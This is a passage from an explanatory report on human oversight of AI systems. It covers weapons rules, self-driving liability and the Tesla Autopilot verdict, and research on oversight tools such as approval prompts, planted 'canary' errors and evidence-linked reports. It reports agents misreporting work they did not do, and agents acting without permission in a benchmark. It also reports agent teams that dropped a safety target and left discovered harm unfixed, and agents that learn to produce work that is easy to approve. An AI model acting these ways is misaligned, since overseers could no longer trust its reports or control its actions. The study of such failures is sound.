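A Senate committee had meanwhile proposed to write the phrase into law and spell out what it involves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements, including ways to intervene, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Such records would let investigators see what information an approving officer had. The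 bill was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing the subject in Geneva and decide by consensus. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that the two countries might block a document that could lead to international rules. The expert group did adopt its final report that day, according to a United Nations transcript.

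At the full conference in November, states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty and agreed only to keep talking, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a weakened text that leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. A commander's international duties therefore still come from the general laws of war, which require the same precautions whatever the weapon.

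### A maker's limits

Makers can also try to restrict the use of their systems by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected changes to its Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had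 found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that could restrict its software during a war, but a maker may know better than a commander what its model can't safely do. Contract limits are also hard to apply while people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, a problem discussed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

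### Users in charge and remote supervisors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility for driving from the person in the driving seat to a company. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is a "user-in-charge" and is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. They must still be fit to take over, and they keep other duties, such as having insurance.

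The car may prompt the user to take control, but it must give them enough time and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. If it gives ten seconds' notice and runs a red light after two, the user has committed no offence. Once the ten seconds are over, the immunity ends and the user is responsible as an ordinary driver. This rule fits the evidence on takeovers better than one that requires people to react at once, provided that regulators insist on realistic notice periods.

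A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle drives badly, and managers can face criminal charges over false or missing safety information. A robotaxi with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. Regulators would therefore respond to a mistake like the one in Austin by looking mainly at the companies rather than the assistant who typed "No".

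Under a separate British law of 2018, people injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer without waiting for the companies to settle who was to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the whole 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads in approved areas since 1 December 2025, under different rules from those for remote assistance. The remote driver has a driver's duties and controls one vehicle at a time. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is also liable for damage.

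Under a German law of 2021, a self-driving vehicle has a "technical supervisor" instead of a driver. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to switch it off, assess manoeuvres it proposes and act when it reports a fault. The vehicle must reject an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people. As in Austin, that safeguard works only if the vehicle detects the danger.

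### Benavides v. Tesla

A driver who uses level 2 automation has no such immunity. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

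Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' side argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a Miami jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

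The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Tesla multiplies its own share, which gives a cap of $129 million and a total of $172 million. The victims' side multiplies the full compensation, which gives a cap of $387 million and would leave the award unchanged.

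In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and objects to a legal duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

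The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla doesn't deserve punishment because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow from the jury's division of fault alone, because a driver may be mostly to blame for one crash while the manufacturer's design endangers thousands of other people. Tesla has a better argument if its conduct wasn't bad enough to meet Florida's standard for punitive damages, and the appeals court could accept that argument without changing the division of fault.

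Unlike the prosecution after the Tempe crash, which charged only the operator, this civil case let the jury divide responsibility between a person and a company. The percentages reflect the jury's judgement and don't measure how much each party physically contributed to the crash. If the verdict stands, makers will have a strong financial reason to plan for drivers who stop paying attention.

### When the software acted on its own

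In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

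Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company would find it at least as hard to disown an agent it had authorised to issue refunds or cancel bookings.

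California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

If Ben sued Ana in California, she couldn't escape liability just because the agent had chosen which files to delete. She could still argue that the agent's maker had promised a recycle bin, or that she had no reason to expect the loss. Ben would also have to prove that she had breached a duty to him, because the law doesn't make people automatically liable for their agents. AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap. Victims of the harms Matthias worried about, which nobody could have predicted, may still go uncompensated.

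Liability for defective products can apply regardless of fault. A 2024 EU directive extends this liability to software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers the loss of private data but not of data used for work, so it wouldn't help Ben recover the value of his interviews.

### Is it enough to have someone there?

The word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act suggests that having an overseer isn't enough to comply. But the Act sets no measure of effectiveness, such as the share of errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works.

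The choice between a checklist and an experiment could decide who passes. A checklist might have approved Anthropic's arrangement, because its paid testers could read each command and refuse it. But the testers let most of the dangerous commands through, a weakness that an experiment would have exposed. Experiments cost more, however, and a small employer can't easily run one for every system it buys. It would make sense to require them of makers first, and of deployers where mistakes could do serious harm.

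European data protection law is already stricter about what counts as human involvement, and Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations learn from it. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, a token human step doesn't avoid the restriction, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the restriction to a German credit-scoring company, ruling that the score itself could count as the decision if a lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender made the final choice.

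A court that applied the same reasoning to weapons would ask how strongly an officer's approval depended on the software's proposal. Under Directive 3000.09, the test is instead whether an operator selected the target, which an army can show with a signature. The directive's rules on testing and displays require more than an operator's presence, but its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives armies an incentive merely to have an operator present.

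In Britain, the law on self-driving cars no longer expects the person in the seat to prevent an accident that the car hasn't warned them about. Civil courts can also hold a manufacturer liable even when a person was supervising the machine, as the Benavides jury did, but only after someone is hurt and sues. Article 26 comes closest to keeping employees from becoming a moral crumple zone, because it makes the employer responsible for their training, authority and support.

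## What helps an overseer stay aware and answerable?

From December 2027, EU law will require employers to support the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't specify which kinds of support are effective. Researchers have tested some measures on people and others only on software, and several are still proposals.

### Displays that show what the machine is doing

Designers call a display transparent if it shows what a machine is doing and why. A well-known scheme from 2014 has three tiers, which roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first shows the machine's goals, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds its predictions. A self-driving car's screen might show that the car is changing lanes because the lorry ahead is slow, and that the car will probably move back in 20 seconds.

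*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. Their radar screen showed aircraft from above, which made conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. An automated aid suggested how to keep the aircraft apart, and half of the participants also had a side view that showed heights. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would create a conflict with a third aircraft. The side view greatly reduced the harm from this first failure, though it had helped only slightly when the aid was right. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the airspace correctly.

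The side view showed controllers the heights, so they could check the advice against them. An explanation based on the aid's faulty reasoning might only have made the bad advice more convincing.

Other evidence on transparency is mixed. Some reviews link it to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. But the human factors researcher Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The evidence is also thin. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) includes only 17 experiments, despite a wide search across safety-critical fields.

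Uncertainty is especially hard to display. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, imagines a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. The figure comes from the robot's model, so it could be just as high in fog, or in front of a cardboard cut-out made to fool the sensor. Devitt suggests giving commanders a range instead of a single number, so they can see how firm an estimate is. This may slow people who dislike ambiguity, although research she cites found that practising with uncertain information beforehand helps people decide faster.

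In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a side panel for people using software agents. It lists the choices the agent has made where the user's instructions left room, suggests ideas, and lets the user ask questions while the agent works. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with the panel and one without. They spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without it and 13% with it. Their median rating of how involved they felt rose from 3.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and six of them noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

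However, the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5.0. Some of the extra effort went into the task itself, and some into working out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's work. Many participants also watched the panel instead of the code. The study shows that a display can keep people's attention on the task, but it didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes.

### Handing work back

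Adaptive automation gives people practice at doing the task themselves, which a display doesn't, by moving work between person and machine as they go. It may hand a task back at fixed intervals, when the person's attention seems to drop, or when the person asks. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a simulated cockpit where an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants who took over the monitoring for ten minutes midway through noticed more of the automation's later failures than those who never took over.

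*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combines studies from 2000 to 2025 and finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. But these averages include the effect of taking work away from people who are too busy, so they are weak evidence about the effect of handing it back. A badly timed handover can also add to the workload, for example if a pilot gets a task back in the middle of a storm.

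Designers can also leave part of the task with the person throughout. In an experiment that Wickens describes, participants moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, by hand with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot performed best in normal runs but worst when the system received the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The guidance line helped people steer better in normal runs and did little harm when it was wrong.

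Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that overseers of software agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. Suppose an agent triples what a developer produces in an hour, and the developer works by hand for 4 hours of a 40-hour week. Output falls about 7%, from the equivalent of 120 hours of manual work to 112 (36 × 3 + 4). That is a modest loss if this practice keeps the developer able to judge the agent's code, but it isn't clear how much practice is needed.

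### Practising for failure

Wickens argues that people cope worst with a system's first failure because they don't expect it. Trainers can stage that first failure during a practice session. In the life-support studies described earlier, participants who had seen the aid fail during training tended to check it more. This training takes time, and it prepares people best for the kinds of failure the trainer has thought of.

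Devitt proposes running simulations at a different speed from the real system. A commander could review a cyber defence program's decisions in slow motion, or watch weeks of an underwater drone's patrol in an afternoon. This would let people see patterns they would miss in real time, though Devitt doesn't report testing this.

Employers can also test overseers at work by planting errors in an agent's output, much as an army could test its reviewers with false targets. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries". An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. But a few canaries aren't enough to measure one person's skill precisely. If an overseer catches 10 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Results for a whole team are more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance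 and that an employer could misuse it to rate staff. People might also get better at spotting canaries without getting better at spotting real errors.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

In the earlier example, 100 permission prompts took a developer 50 minutes a day. If only five actions needed approval, the developer could spend ten minutes on each in the same total time. The five should be those that could do the most harm and are hardest to undo. Reading a file in a test folder is harmless, so it wouldn't need approval. Overwriting a live database might, because it is serious and the developer can reverse it only with a working backup. So might sending an email, since nobody can reliably take it back.

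Developers can also make actions easier to undo. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and emails wait an hour before they go out, fewer actions need approval in advance.

Any method of sorting actions will make mistakes. In the earlier example, 25 of the year's prompts were dangerous, and about 22 got through at the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. Suppose the sorting sends 20 of the 25 to the developer and lets five run without review. Fewer dangerous actions will get through than before if the developer catches more than 17% of the 20. That is a low bar for someone with ten minutes per action, but the other five need another safeguard.

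*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared approving an agent's actions with two other ways to involve a person, answering the agent's questions and giving feedback on its drafts. The tasks included airline bookings, coding and research, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the human. Thirty-five tasks involved actions that required permission. The agent never took such an action without permission when its only way to involve the human was to ask for approval. When it could only ask questions, or only get feedback, it acted without permission in about half of these tasks.

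This test measured whether the agent got permission, not whether the human was right to give it, so a human who approved everything could also have scored 100%. Approval was also less useful than questions for clearing up misunderstandings. When the agent lacked information, asking questions let it complete 48% of the tasks it had failed on its own, compared with 33% for approval. It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask about goals before it settles on a plan, and to ask for permission just before a risky step.

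Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing related changes together so the reviewer can see their combined effect. For important decisions, the reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This makes it harder to go along with the agent without thinking, but it takes longer, and some early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

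### Reports tied to evidence

A report is quicker to read than a log of several thousand steps, but agents sometimes report things they haven't done. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that links each point in a report to its source. A program divides the record of the agent's work into small pieces, such as a command together with its result, and labels each piece with its location. It then groups the pieces by request, action and response. This part uses no language model, so it can't invent evidence. A language model then reads the organised record and lists the decisions that the user should check, with references.

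For example, an agent might report that it left 300 incomplete records out of an analysis, with a reference to the command that removed them and the number it returned. The user could then confirm the removal and decide whether the missing records would distort the result.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight language models received the record only up to the objection and had to find the decision that led to it. With the organised record, their average score rose from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the decision and from 0.51 to 0.56 for locating the evidence.

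The models still often failed to identify the decision that had bothered the user. A carefully referenced report could therefore make an overseer wrongly confident that it leaves out nothing important. The scores also don't measure whether the reports helped people make better decisions. For now, such reports are a good place to start a review, but the overseer should also read parts of the original record.

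### When to step in

An overseer who spots a mistake may not need to correct it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made in web and desktop tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In desktop tasks they recovered from 55% of errors, typically within two steps, and in web tasks from 33%, typically within three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors in desktop tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

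These figures suggest how long an overseer might wait before stepping in. Of every 100 desktop errors, agents eventually fixed about 55, at least half of those within two steps. If an error remains after two steps, the chance that the agent will fix it falls from 55% to about 38% or less. Some recoveries took as many as 78 steps.

Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not fix. They didn't test what happens when someone intervenes, so the study can't show that waiting leads to better results. Waiting makes sense only if the error does no lasting damage in the meantime. An overseer can give an agent a few more steps if it has typed into the wrong search box, but needs to stop it at once if it is deleting the wrong folder.

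In HAS-Bench, human intervention sometimes made results worse. Wu, Huang and colleagues compared an equal partnership, in which agent and human responded to each other, with a version in which the human volunteered information at a fixed point. Across 145 coding and research tasks, volunteering information fixed 27 tasks that had failed in the equal partnership but broke 13 that had succeeded. In coding it fixed 19 and broke 6, while in research it fixed 8 and broke 7. The researchers attributed the harm to input that was too early, redundant or distracting.

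They ran each task only once in each version, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The simulated person also spoke at a set moment, whatever the agent was doing, whereas a real person would choose when to speak. The result is still a reason not to judge overseers by how often they intervene.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these remedies are urgent because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to critical thinking, which people practise less when an agent does the work. Approving a stream of actions also tires people and encourages shortcuts. The harm could compound if developers train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

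To prevent this, they want developers to build in pauses before risky actions, group items for review into sensible batches and automate any checks that don't require judgement. They ask organisations that use agents to provide breaks, rotate staff, share long tasks between people and drop output targets that reward quick approval. They also say that nobody should give an approval they benefit from.

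The paper is an argument based on other research, much of it about automation or AI use in general. It doesn't clearly separate the effects of overseeing work from the effects of no longer doing it. A developer who stops writing code will probably get worse at it whether or not they answer permission prompts. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed system.

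Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it may be a reason to ask people to authorise fewer actions.

One argument for replacing routine approval with automated checks is that they don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped 89% of the planted commands, while people stopped 13.6%. Developers probably learn little about the code from reading hundreds of routine commands anyway. Automated checks are weaker when the danger depends on what the user wanted, and a check that uses a language model may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

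The two positions are closer than they look, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks. How people use the time they save matters most. If they use it to run more agents, they will understand each one less. They could instead spend it on plans, the few risky approvals and doing some of the work themselves. The evidence favours replacing routine approvals, but nobody has compared these two uses of the time.

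### Limits set in advance

Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others are out of contact for weeks. Devitt proposes that commanders take responsibility for such machines beforehand, in what she calls an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves.

The commander first works through possible situations in simulations, with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. The commander then signs a directive that covers:

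- what the machine can do, and its weaknesses
- the conditions it can work in
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals and the risks they accept
- what the manufacturer answers for and what the commander answers for
- safety procedures
- how to recover a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for a later review.

The planning behind a directive matters as much as the document itself. A patient's refusal carries less weight if the doctors left out important facts. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander given only partial information can't take full moral responsibility. A directive could therefore protect an overseer from unfair blame by recording what the manufacturer and advisers told them.

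Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. She replies that machines are easier to limit than illnesses, and that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement. Her reply is more convincing for an underwater drone with a fixed search area than for a software agent that must interpret a written instruction. An agent's most important limits should be enforced through its access permissions, so that it can't do what the directive forbids even if it misreads the directive.

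### A named person and a usable record

When several people share an agent, each may assume that somebody else is watching it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The usual remedy is to name one person who must answer for the result. This takes that person's time, and it is fair only if they can see what the agent does and have the authority to stop it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar problem among AI agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had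 to decide which to sacrifice.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or fix the harm they discovered. Reviewing each other's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program.

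The safety score rewarded caution, since a program that treated every patient would have scored perfectly while using four times the budget. The gap was also much smaller, at 3 to 17 points, in a task about recommending news articles. More importantly, all the agents were Claude models, so the study doesn't show that naming a safety lead works for people. A human lead can get tired, worry about their career or take the blame for a manager's decisions. The result still supports testing the idea on people, with a lead who has real authority.

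The named person also needs a record to answer from, including the instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and what the approver saw before each decision. Someone has to read at least part of it. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs a week, 10 of them contain a serious fault, and a reviewer reads 50 chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one faulty run in a week, and about 87% over four weeks. Random review therefore works well for finding recurring faults, but it will usually miss a fault that happens once, so the runs with the highest stakes need a separate review.

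### One task, divided up

Leila runs an online shop with 20,000 customer records, and about 1,500 pairs of them look like duplicates. She wants a software agent to merge the duplicates and email the customers whose details change. The name, email address and postal address all match in 1,380 pairs, but the other 120 are doubtful.

| Treatment | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Read a copy of the records without payment details, look for duplicates, test merges on the copy | Mistakes affect only the copy |
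| Runs, and Leila reviews a sample of the log | Merge the 1,380 matching pairs in the live database, with the old versions kept for 90 days | Leila can undo a wrong merge |
| Needs approval | The rule for what counts as a match, each of the 120 doubtful merges, and the text and recipients of the emails | These need judgement, or can't be undone |
| Forbidden | Delete records permanently, open payment details, change its own access, switch off the log or the backups | The harm could be permanent or hidden |

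Approving all 1,500 merges at 30 seconds each would take Leila 12.5 hours. Instead, she spends two minutes on each doubtful pair, four hours in total, and one hour checking 60 of the matching pairs. For the first ten doubtful pairs, she decides before looking at the agent's suggestion. If she often disagrees with the agent, she corrects the rule before going on.

If she finds no mistakes among the 60, the error rate in the rest is probably below 5%. But 5% of 1,380 would still be 69 wrong merges, so she keeps the old versions. The agent sends the first 20 emails, then waits a day so customers can report a problem before it reaches everyone else.

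Leila enforces the bans through the agent's account, which has no permission to do anything forbidden. Before the work starts, she uses that account to try to delete a dummy record and checks that the attempt fails. She also restores one record from the backup to make sure the backup works. The agent must stop if it finds many more matches than expected, or if it still hits the same error after a few attempts. The emails give Leila's name and phone number. She has the authority to stop the agent, and she has the old records she needs to correct a mistake.
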